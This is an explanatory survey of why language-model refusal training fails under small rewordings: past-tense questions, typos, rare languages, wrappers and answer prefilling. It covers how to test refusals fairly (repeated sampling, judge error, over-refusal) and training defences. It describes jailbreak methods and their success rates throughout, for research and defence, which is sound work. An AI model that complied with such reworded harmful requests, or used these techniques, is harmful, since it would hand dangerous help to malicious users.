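# Making AI refusals hold under small input changes: training methods beyond refusal training and the evidence for them

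## Refusal training and why small changes of wording defeat it

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with malware, fraud or weapons. It works well on requests that state their aim plainly, but much less well when someone puts the same request in the past tense, misspells it, translates it into a rare language or surrounds it with other text. A change like this, which alters the wording of a request but keeps its meaning, is called an input perturbation. A jailbreak is any input that gets a safety-trained model to give help it would otherwise refuse. Simply training a model to refuse more often is a poor solution, because the model then also refuses harmless requests that look harmful, a fault called over-refusal.

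### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors, called activations, and the vector at each position includes information from earlier positions. The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token in an answer therefore depends on the request and on the answer so far.

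Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text fluently and rarely refuses anything. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then collect requests x with suitable answers y, which are refusals when the request is harmful. They adjust the model to reduce the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which makes each token of the answer more probable given the request and the tokens before it.

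The next stage uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and developers fit a reward model that predicts those preferences. They then train the language model on answers it generates itself, making the ones that score well more likely. The training objective usually limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe GPT-4 builds on, the objective includes a penalty for departing from the model as it was before this stage and a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It takes pairs of answers to the same request, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

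No training set can include every phrasing of every harmful request, so developers supply a few phrasings for each kind of harm and rely on the model to generalise to the rest.

### Five kinds of perturbation

Character noise changes the letters but leaves the words recoverable, as with typos, digits in place of letters, another script, or an encoding. Natural rewording puts the request in a sentence that an ordinary person might write, in another tense, another language, or just other words. Wrappers add text around an unchanged request, such as a fictional role for the model to play or rules about the format of the answer. Optimised strings are tokens, found by a computer search, that make the model more likely to comply when placed next to the request. They often look like gibberish to people.

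An attacker can leave the request unchanged and write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, and Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) noted in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Anthropic's interface for its Claude models also allowed this at the time.

Character noise can reduce refusals without making models comply. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, replaced letters with digits in 200 harmful English requests and gave them to ten open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Refusals fell from 98.0% to 47.8%, but 51.8% of the answers were off topic and only 0.4% addressed the request. A test that counts every lost refusal as a jailbreak would have greatly overstated how often the attack worked.

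### The past-tense study

Research on this problem began with a finding about verb tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that spans ten categories of harm. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each request 20 times as a question about the past, and sent every version to the model under test. A request counted as broken if GPT-4, acting as judge, rated at least one of the 20 answers as a jailbreak. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense, and scored everything again with other judges. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of requests broken.

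| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, Llama-3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 | 47 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 |

Allowing twenty attempts per request makes the attack more likely to succeed, but GPT-4o complied with 57% of the requests at the first rewording. The choice of model to judge whether an attack succeeded affects the results more. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, instructed to look for specific harmful detail, the measured success rate halved for Phi-3-Mini and fell to 65% for GPT-4o. Llama-3 8B resisted the attack well partly because its system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) urged it to be safe, while the other models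 ran with their defaults.

The past-tense attack worked best on malware, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, where it succeeded on nearly every request on most models. It worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that requests in those categories contain telling words that trigger a refusal in any tense. They also compared the past-tense attack, which was previously unknown, with an older, known attack that used strings other researchers had optimised against the open model Vicuna. With Llama-3 70B as judge, the older attack's success rate fell from 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1% on the newer GPT-4o, while the past-tense attack's rose from 47% to 65%.

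R2D2, a model with adversarial training, and OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, were also vulnerable to past-tense requests. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on such requests paired with refusals largely removed the weakness, though it also made the model refuse harmless requests somewhat more often.

These models have all been superseded, but the gap was still present in newer models at least a year later. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on requests, in English and Hausa, about crimes and abuses typical of Nigeria. The past tense again did worst, with 15.6% of answers judged safe, compared with 40.0% in the present tense and 57.2% in the future. Because the models answered most of the present-tense requests unsafely too, these rates are not comparable with those from 2024.

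### Three explanations

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two of the existing explanations and tests them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety evaluations.

Wei and colleagues call the first mismatched generalisation. Pretraining is far broader than safety training, so a model may be able to read and answer kinds of requests that its safety examples don't cover. Their clearest example is text in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits. An attack that used it succeeded on 34% of the requests to GPT-4 and 38% of those to Claude v1.3. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo it succeeded on 3%, and 91% of the outcomes were unclear, because that model could not follow the encoding. Greater ability had created a vulnerability that the weaker model did not have, which is why they doubt that scale alone will fix such vulnerabilities.

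The other explanation in *Jailbroken* is competing objectives, meaning conflicts between the things a model has learned to do. Training rewards the model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, as well as for refusing, and a wrapper can make these goals conflict. When a wrapper told GPT-4 to begin with an eager phrase, 22% of the requests got through, against 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting. With rules against the usual language of refusal, 25% got through, and with the opposite rules, none did. There were only 32 requests, so 22% against 6% means seven against two, and the controls support the explanation only weakly. The argument from the training objective is stronger. As long as RLHF includes terms that tie the model to its pretraining, there is a trade-off between those terms and safety, however much data one adds.

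A question in the past tense contains no instruction that conflicts with refusing, so competing objectives explain the attack poorly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion class it as mismatched generalisation, and the success of fine-tuning on past-tense examples supports this. However, distance from the training examples cannot fully explain the failures. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, generated about 1,000 ordinary paraphrases of each JailbreakBench request. GPT-4o refused every original, but at least one paraphrase succeeded for 67% of the requests, which shows that failures begin close to the training data. On average, though, only about 22 in 1,000 paraphrases succeeded, whereas a past-tense rewording worked on the same model more than half the time. The two studies used different judges, but that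 is unlikely to account for such a large gap, so something about tense in particular weakens refusals.

Qi and colleagues offer a third explanation, that refusal training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers made the corresponding base model, which had no safety training, start with a refusal phrase, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. They also compared the two models' next-token probabilities at each point in harmful answers, and found that these differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. As they supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the success rate of attacks on the trained models rose from near zero to over 50%.

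Neither SFT nor RLHF corrects this shortcut. SFT examples don't include answers that begin to help with a crime and then break off to refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the model produces, and a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what would follow one. Shallow refusals also explain why the searches that produce optimised strings aim for a compliant opening, since a model that has written one tends to continue with the harmful answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reached a compatible result by examining the model's internals. It tested directions, layers and attention heads (the components that carry information between positions) and found no compact part on which refusal depends. The only compact weak point it found was the start of the answer.

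The shallowness of refusals does not explain why a change of tense can stop a response from opening with an apology. Mismatched generalisation can explain that first failure, and shallowness can explain why nothing later in the response corrects it. The explanations are compatible, but none is settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the specific reasons insufficiently understood.

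Measurements of activations don't show which explanation is right either. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, earlier work showed that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the encoding of harmfulness remains. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks weakened the encoding of harmfulness in most of the models it examined. Both probably happen, with different attacks.

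### Why refusals cross languages but not tenses

Refusals survive many translations, even though translating a request changes every word and changing its tense alters only a few. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave several models 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English and fewer than 4% in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Russian. They also computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing this component from a model's activations makes the model comply, and adding it makes the model refuse. The direction computed from English requests had the same effect in other languages, and the directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

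Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesize that models represent the same concept similarly in different languages, so a refusal learned in English also applies in other languages. In their account, models must represent the past and present tenses differently because their meanings differ, so a refusal learned in one tense may not apply to the other.

Refusal training transfers well only to languages the model knows well. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 25.0% of the requests in Japanese and 82.9% in Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured compliance by Qwen2.5-14B at 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Compliance here means any answer without a refusal, and Bin Safi's off-topic answers suggest that real help was rarer. Some of the good results in large European languages may also come from refusal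 examples in those languages, and these figures cannot separate that effect from transfer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite Li, Yong and Bach (2024), *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, for the transfer of refusal training, but that study showed that DPO on English text reduced toxic continuations in 17 languages. Li, Yong and Bach describe transfer for the refusal of malicious instructions as limited.

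There is some direct evidence that a model's representation of tense contributes to these failures. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) compared the internal computations of four open models on requests where the past tense defeated refusal and requests where it did not, and identified a small set of attention heads specific to the failures. In Llama-3.1 8B, a simple classifier could distinguish past from present tense about 77% of the time using the activations of the best of these heads. Switching the heads off lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, from starting levels between 28% and 51%, while switching off random heads lowered it by one or two points, so most of the effect has other causes. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) found a similar pattern in requests that a model refuses as a statement but not as a question followed by an affirmation. The two forms produced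 different activations, and intervening on the difference restored the refusal in 12 of 13 selected cases.

The hypothesis does not explain why the future tense was a weaker attack than the past tense on every model in the table, since the future tense needs its own representation just as much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the fine-tuning data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat questions about history as more benign. Nobody outside the companies can check the first suggestion because the data are not public.

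### Which explanation each remedy addresses

The most direct way to address mismatched generalisation is to add perturbed requests to the training data, so that the examples cover the changed wording. Methods that generate natural variants automatically do this on a larger scale. With either approach, the model may still fail on kinds of change that the data doesn't include. Training the model to answer a changed prompt as it answers the plain one addresses the same gap. It also bears on competing objectives, because the model learns to disregard text wrapped around the request. Adversarial training uses a search to find inputs that safety training missed. If the search looks for inputs that make the model begin its response by complying, it also bears on the problem of shallow refusals.

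A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it. Training on internal activations ties the model's behaviour to that representation, however the request is worded, so it is least effective when a perturbation weakens the representation itself. Training refusals to persist past the first few words of an answer makes them less dependent on those words. This also addresses attacks that supply the opening of the answer, which training on reworded requests does not cover. There is evidence that training can affect later parts of the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and the 100th token.

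Training models to reason about safety rules before they answer mainly addresses competing objectives, because the model works out which rule takes priority before it starts its answer. It may also help with mismatched generalisation. When Bin Safi asked models to decode a rewritten request and then respond to the decoded text, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script, without retraining.

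## How to test whether refusals hold

A test of refusals starts with harmful requests that were not used in the model's training. The tester changes each request in several ways, including some that the training data did not cover, and sends every version a fixed number of times. The tester also sends the unchanged requests the same number of times, because repetition alone breaks some refusals. A judge, either another model or a simple rule, decides which answers count as harmful help. Finally, the tester measures over-refusal on harmless requests, both unchanged and changed in the same ways. Most of these choices can move the result by tens of percentage points.

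### Choosing the requests

Several public sets of harmful requests are available for testing. JailbreakBench, which supplied the requests for the past-tense study, pairs its 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. HarmBench has 400 test requests and a separate training split, which suits methods that train on attacks. SORRY-Bench has 450 requests in 45 classes of harm, drawn from ten older datasets. The training and test sets should share no requests, even reworded ones, or the model can pass by recognising the topic. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests, they trained on half of JailbreakBench and tested on the other half.

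Some test sets contain requests that are not harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) read 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks, and found a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any attack. A rate that high can mean that the test set is faulty rather than the model.

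Small test sets also give imprecise results. With 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ten points either way, so a five-point gain from a new defence could be due to chance.

### Choosing the perturbations

A model trained on past-tense requests should be tested both on those and on kinds of change that its training left out, such as misspellings or another grammatical form. Success on the past tense alone would show only that the model had learned what its developers taught it. Results are best reported separately for each kind of change, because an average can hide one that nearly always gets past the model's refusals.

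Best-of-all attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several kinds of attack succeeds. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports it alongside each attack's own rate as a measure of the worst case. If three attacks each break 20% of the requests, the best-of-all ASR is 20% if they all break the same requests and 60% if no two break the same request. Adding attacks can raise this rate but never lower it, so two figures are comparable only if they use the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

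### Counting attempts

Because there is usually some randomness in a model's choice of tokens, the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. For n requests and k attempts at each, the attack success rate is

ASR(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ max(J(qᵢ, yᵢ₁), …, J(qᵢ, yᵢₖ)),

where yᵢₜ is the model's answer to request qᵢ on attempt t, and J is 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful help and 0 if not.

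If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that refuses 99% of the time therefore has a 22% chance of complying at least once in 25 attempts, and a 63% chance in 100.

Real requests don't all have the same p. In the past-tense study, GPT-4o complied with 57% of the 100 requests on the first attempt and 88% within 20 attempts. If every request had had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the share that failed all 20 times would have been 0.43²⁰, or less than one in ten million. But 12 requests failed every time, so some requests must be very likely to succeed with this method and others very unlikely.

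The average success rate of single attempts does not show how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose that two models both average 1%. If every request has a 1% chance on the first model, its ASR after 100 attempts is 63%. If one request in 100 always succeeds on the second model and the others never do, its ASR is still 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, on two Llama 2 chat models. The success rate of single attempts stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the ASR over 49 attempts rose with temperature because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

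Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a way of forecasting. They assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It follows that for large k

ASR(k) ≈ 1 − C·k^(−α),

where C is a constant and α describes how many requests have chances close to zero. The more there are, the smaller α is and the more slowly the ASR rises. With α at 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the share of unbroken requests by 60%. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler estimate was off by twelve.

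The ranking of attacks can also change with k. Against GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that random changes to the text were less effective than the ADV-LLM attack on a single attempt, but more effective by the fifteenth. If people can query a model freely, testing only one attempt per request would therefore have led evaluators to misjudge which attack was more dangerous. Publishing the whole curve of ASR against k is more informative than publishing a single point.

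Testers can also count a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does. This rate falls as k grows and measures how reliably an attack works. The ordinary definition, which counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, is more relevant to defenders because one harmful answer is usually bad enough.

### Judges and thresholds

In the past-tense study, the success rate on GPT-4o was 88% with GPT-4 as judge and 65% with the stricter Llama-3 70B. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it broke the rules and met the request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also scored the same answers with a rule that counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which gave 73%. This rule is crude, as it gave a 34% success rate for plain requests to GPT-4o mini, where both model judges gave 1%.

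StrongREJECT is a scoring method meant to measure how useful an answer would be to someone with harmful aims. A judge model notes whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

which runs from 0 to 1. Testers commonly count an answer as harmful when z is above 0.5. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and just misses, while a 4 and a 3 give 0.625.

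The choice of scoring method can reverse a conclusion. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests. Translating requests into rarely used languages was the most successful attack under the refusal-phrase rule (96.0%) but the least successful under StrongREJECT's criteria, applied by the model Qwen3-30B (2.7%). The researchers read one model's 50 final answers to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. *MultiBreak* (2026) scored attacks with two recently released judges, and the success rates from the two judges differed by about 30% on two of the models tested.

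Judges do worst on the answers that make up an attack's success rate, which are those flagged as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance. People labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the finding applies to hard cases rather than to judges' overall accuracy. Taking the majority view of several judges would not solve the problem, since on some requests all four gave the same verdict and the people disagreed with it.

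Errors like these matter less if they are the same for every model, but often they are not. If α now stands for the true success rate of single attempts, the expected measured rate is

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on one model, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because of the judge. A defence that changes the style of a model's answers could produce the same illusion, so testers need to check the judge against human labels for each model and each kind of perturbation. With those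 two error rates they can solve the equation for α.

False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, just as successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never gives harmful help will appear to fail on 22% of requests over 25 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. It also suggests multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack that tries many random variations had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

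### Repeating the plain request

A test with many attempts per request needs a baseline of unchanged requests, repeated equally often, to separate the effect of a perturbation from the effect of asking again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and none succeeded under any judge when they sampled one answer to each. When they sampled 100 answers to each at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the success rate was 100% by the refusal-phrase rule and 50% by StrongREJECT's criteria. The 100% is certainly too high, because some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, but even a 50% rate means that one refusal is weak evidence that a model is robust.

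Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the same model, at a high temperature, to each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts. These two figures are only roughly comparable, because they come from different judges and the set contains the harmless questions described above. Most of the other methods had scored below 60% on this model, which is worse than repeating the request. Chouldechova and colleagues also object to a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023), who credited their own method with 89% and an older one with 31%, but gave their own 392 attempts per request and the older one a single attempt. Over 392 independent attempts, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at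 least once.

### Harmless requests, plain and perturbed

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so ASR means little without a measure of over-refusal. XSTest, the usual choice, has 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. JailbreakBench also includes harmless requests for this purpose.

Testers often send these harmless requests only in their original wording, so they can't tell whether a model has learned to refuse anything misspelt or with odd text attached. Such a model would do well on perturbed harmful requests for the wrong reason. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, saw signs of this in R2D2, which refused more harmless questions as the random strings attached to them got longer.

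Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) give an example of the fuller measurement in *Mood Matters*. They took JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless requests, which are all commands, and rewrote each one in seven other grammatical forms. They then gave them all to Gemma-2 2B, a small open model. The table gives the percentage refused.

| Form of the request | Harmful, refused | Harmless, refused |
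|---|---|---|
| Command | 100 | 25 |
| Statement | 98 | 30 |
| Passive question | 90 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | 89 | 16 |
| Future-tense question | 88 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | 83 | 17 |
| Noun phrase in place of the verb | 79 | 13 |
| Conditional | 76 | 8 |

The model refused commands and statements most often in both columns. Changing a command to a conditional lowered correct refusals by 24 points and mistaken refusals by 17. Much of the change was therefore a general drop in the model's readiness to refuse, which can't be seen from the harmful column alone.

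### A well-designed test: random changes to the text

The study by Vega and colleagues covers most of these steps and is a good model for a small laboratory. They tested how well someone with no skill could get around refusals by making random changes to a request. They used all 450 SORRY-Bench requests on 17 open models, three of which had extra training as a defence. They sent each model 25 randomly changed versions of each request for each of six kinds of change. Three kinds inserted a random string at the start, at the end or somewhere inside the request. The other three replaced, added or deleted single characters at random places. The number of characters affected was always 5% of the request's length, so that short requests stayed readable.

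To set the threshold for success, three of the researchers read a sample of 1,220 cases, each with 25 answers, and marked whether any answer complied. For each kind of change, the researchers then chose the number of flagged answers that best balanced false alarms against missed successes. For replaced characters, that number was three out of 25. Counting a request as broken after one flagged answer would have given a false alarm in 19.7% of the cases without a real success. Requiring three reduced this to 4.9% but missed 10.2% of the real successes. On Phi 3 Small, replacing characters raised the success rate by 39 points under the one-answer rule and by 20 under the three-answer rule.

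With calibrated thresholds, the most effective change raised the attack success rate by about 11 to 21 points on the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. Changing single characters raised the rate more than inserting strings did, often by at least twice as much. On Llama 3 8B, which started at 24%, deleting characters raised it by 16 points, while adding a random string at the end raised it by two. Vega and colleagues suspect this is because changing characters splits the request into different tokens, while inserting a string leaves most of the original tokens intact. Changing a larger share of the characters made the attack stronger, but lengthening the strings made little difference, which fits that explanation.

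The starting compliance rates are high partly because SORRY-Bench includes milder categories, such as medical and legal advice. GPT-4o, tested separately, complied with 35% of the plain requests, and deleting characters from them raised that rate by nine percentage points.

In the runs that produced these gains, the model always chose the most probable token, so a plain request could get only one answer. Vega and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random sampling. Their text implies that plain requests also had 25 attempts in this test, although a table caption gives one. At a temperature of 0.7, the gain from deleting characters shrank from 16 points to 8 on Llama 3 8B, and from 12 to 1 on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding random strings at the end did worse than leaving the request unchanged. The calibrated rule requires two flagged answers for deletions but only one for plain requests, which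 somewhat biases this comparison against the attack. Even so, a good part of the original gain evidently came from having 25 attempts.

### Do refusals stay stable across paraphrases?

Random typos are artificial, whereas people often reword requests without trying to break anything. Klerings and colleagues tested 16 open models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on their eight grammatical forms, with ten attempts at each request. The conditional had the highest ASR on every model, and the gap between it and the command form ranged from 15 points on Tulu-3 70B to 71 points on Apertus 8B. Larger size did not reliably reduce this gap, which was wider for the larger model in three of the eight model families.

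The past-tense attack turned commands into questions as well as changing their tense. In the table above, Gemma-2 2B refused all of the harmful commands but failed to refuse 11 harmful questions in the present tense, 12 in the future and 17 in the past. Most of the loss therefore came with the question form, and the past tense added a smaller amount. These are small counts from one model, but an experiment on its activations supports the idea that the command form matters. Klerings and colleagues strengthened an internal feature associated with commands, and the model then refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in another form. Strengthening random features by the same amount had this effect only 18% of the time. They also found that commands made up between 59% and 87% of the English requests they classified in the post-training data of three open model families, depending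 on the family and the stage of training.

Refusals of harmless requests are unstable as well. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 harmless but risky-sounding requests, made up of 2,000 originals and up to five paraphrases of each. For every request that a model refused, they found the five most similar requests that it accepted, and used the model's embeddings and token probabilities to score how differently it processed the two wordings. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the requests, but 41% of Mistral's refusals scored above the threshold for a severe contradiction, against 0.4% of Qwen's. The overall refusal rate alone would have hidden this difference. However, the score also rises when two wordings simply differ more, so it is better for finding suspicious refusals than for ranking models.

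A small change in the wording of a harmful request can stop a model from refusing it. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured how many refusals five Qwen3.5 models dropped after a word substitution in harmful requests. On one set of requests, the model with 2 billion parameters lost 19.5% of its refusals and the one with 27 billion lost 7.6%. The larger model lost 24.2% on the harmful requests that XSTest includes as a contrast to its harmless ones. On the first set, however, a separate judge found that the larger model's share of harmful answers rose by only 0.4 percentage points, so very few of its lost refusals there had turned into harmful help.

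## Adding perturbed requests to the training data

To train a model on perturbed requests, developers make changed copies of harmful requests and pair each copy with a refusal. They then fine-tune the model on these pairs together with ordinary conversations. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding changed copies of training examples to the training set. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training loss as

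λ Σ ℓ(h, refusal) + (1 − λ) Σ ℓ(b, helpful answer),

where h runs over the harmful requests and b over the harmless ones, ℓ is the negative log-probability of the answer, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. With λ at 1, a model could reach the lowest possible loss by refusing everything.

### The past-tense fine-tuning experiment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this remedy on their own attack. They made 394 past-tense rewordings of a random half of JailbreakBench's harmful requests and paired each with the same refusal, "Sorry, I can't help with that". They mixed these with conversations from OpenHermes-2.5, a public dataset, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then tested the model on 20 rewordings of each of the other 50 harmful requests and measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests.

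The 394 rewordings stayed the same, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed. A 2% share of refusals implies about 19,300 ordinary conversations, and a 30% share about 900. The table gives the results with GPT-4 as judge. The last two columns apply the percentages to 50 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones on sensitive topics.

| Refusals in the mix | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal | Broken, of 50 harmful | Refused, of 1,000 harmless |
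|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% | 37 | 30 |
| 2% | 24% | 6% | 12 | 60 |
| 5% | 0% | 22% | 0 | 220 |
| 10% | 2% | 32% | 1 | 320 |
| 30% | 0% | 61% | 0 | 610 |

The 2% mix stops 25 of the 37 successful attacks and adds 30 wrong refusals, or about one for each attack stopped. Raising the share to 5% stops the remaining 12 attacks but adds another 160 wrong refusals, or about 13 for each. Beyond 5%, the model refuses more harmless requests with no measurable benefit. These ratios assume that a service receives 20 sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one, and they rise in proportion to that number.

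The figures are uncertain. With 50 test requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the difference between 3 and 6 wrong refusals in 100 could be chance. The figures for the original model match those from all 100 requests, so they probably don't come from the held-out half alone. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the share of refusals from that of the amount of ordinary data, because the mixes with more refusals contained far fewer conversations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off. They note that the 2% mix already does better on both measures than Llama-3 8B, which had an over-refusal rate of 19% and an ASR of 27%, though Llama-3 had no special training against this attack.

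### Writing the changed copies

Chat models can rephrase requests by the thousands, but their safety training interferes when the requests are harmful. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) calls this approach self-defeating because the model refuses or distorts such requests. It instead produces paraphrases by machine-translating requests into a distant language and back, using software with no safety filter where possible. Klerings and colleagues used Llama-3.3 70B to rephrase each training request, allowing up to five attempts, and dropped the requests for which every attempt failed. Those may well be the most blatantly harmful ones, so a training set made this way can have the fewest examples of the requests that are most important to refuse.

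A rewording can also lose the harmful meaning, and pairing it with a refusal then teaches the model to over-refuse. *INSEP* (2026), a defence against people who edit refusals out of a model's weights, checks for this. Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased 1,627 harmful requests and also translated them into Chinese, Arabic and Japanese and back. A rewording entered the training set only if a judge model found its meaning unchanged and a safety classifier still rated it unsafe. The final set had 5,056 requests. However, this check discards every harmful rewording that the classifier fails to recognise, and the model being trained is likely to miss the same ones.

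*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a much larger set of 262,000 requests with answers. GPT-4 was used to extract about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics from logs of real conversations between users and chatbots. GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, then rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and two classifiers removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer risky. The set has four parts: plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) takes some of its harmful requests from WildJailbreak.

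The number of safety examples matters a lot. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, mixing 2,000 of them with 150,000 ordinary examples made the model noticeably safer, but it took up to 60,000 to raise the share of satisfactory responses (refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones) above 95%.

Training on more jailbreak prompts helps more than selecting the prompts carefully. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activations that each produced in Mistral 7B. They built small training sets by repeatedly adding the prompt whose activations were farthest from those already chosen, and compared these with random sets. With 100 prompts, the model refused 498 of 2,000 WildJailbreak test requests after training on the selected set and 461 after training on the random set. With 50 prompts,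 it refused 141 and 125. Doubling the number of prompts raised the refusal rate by about 17 percentage points, while selecting them by their activations added less than two.

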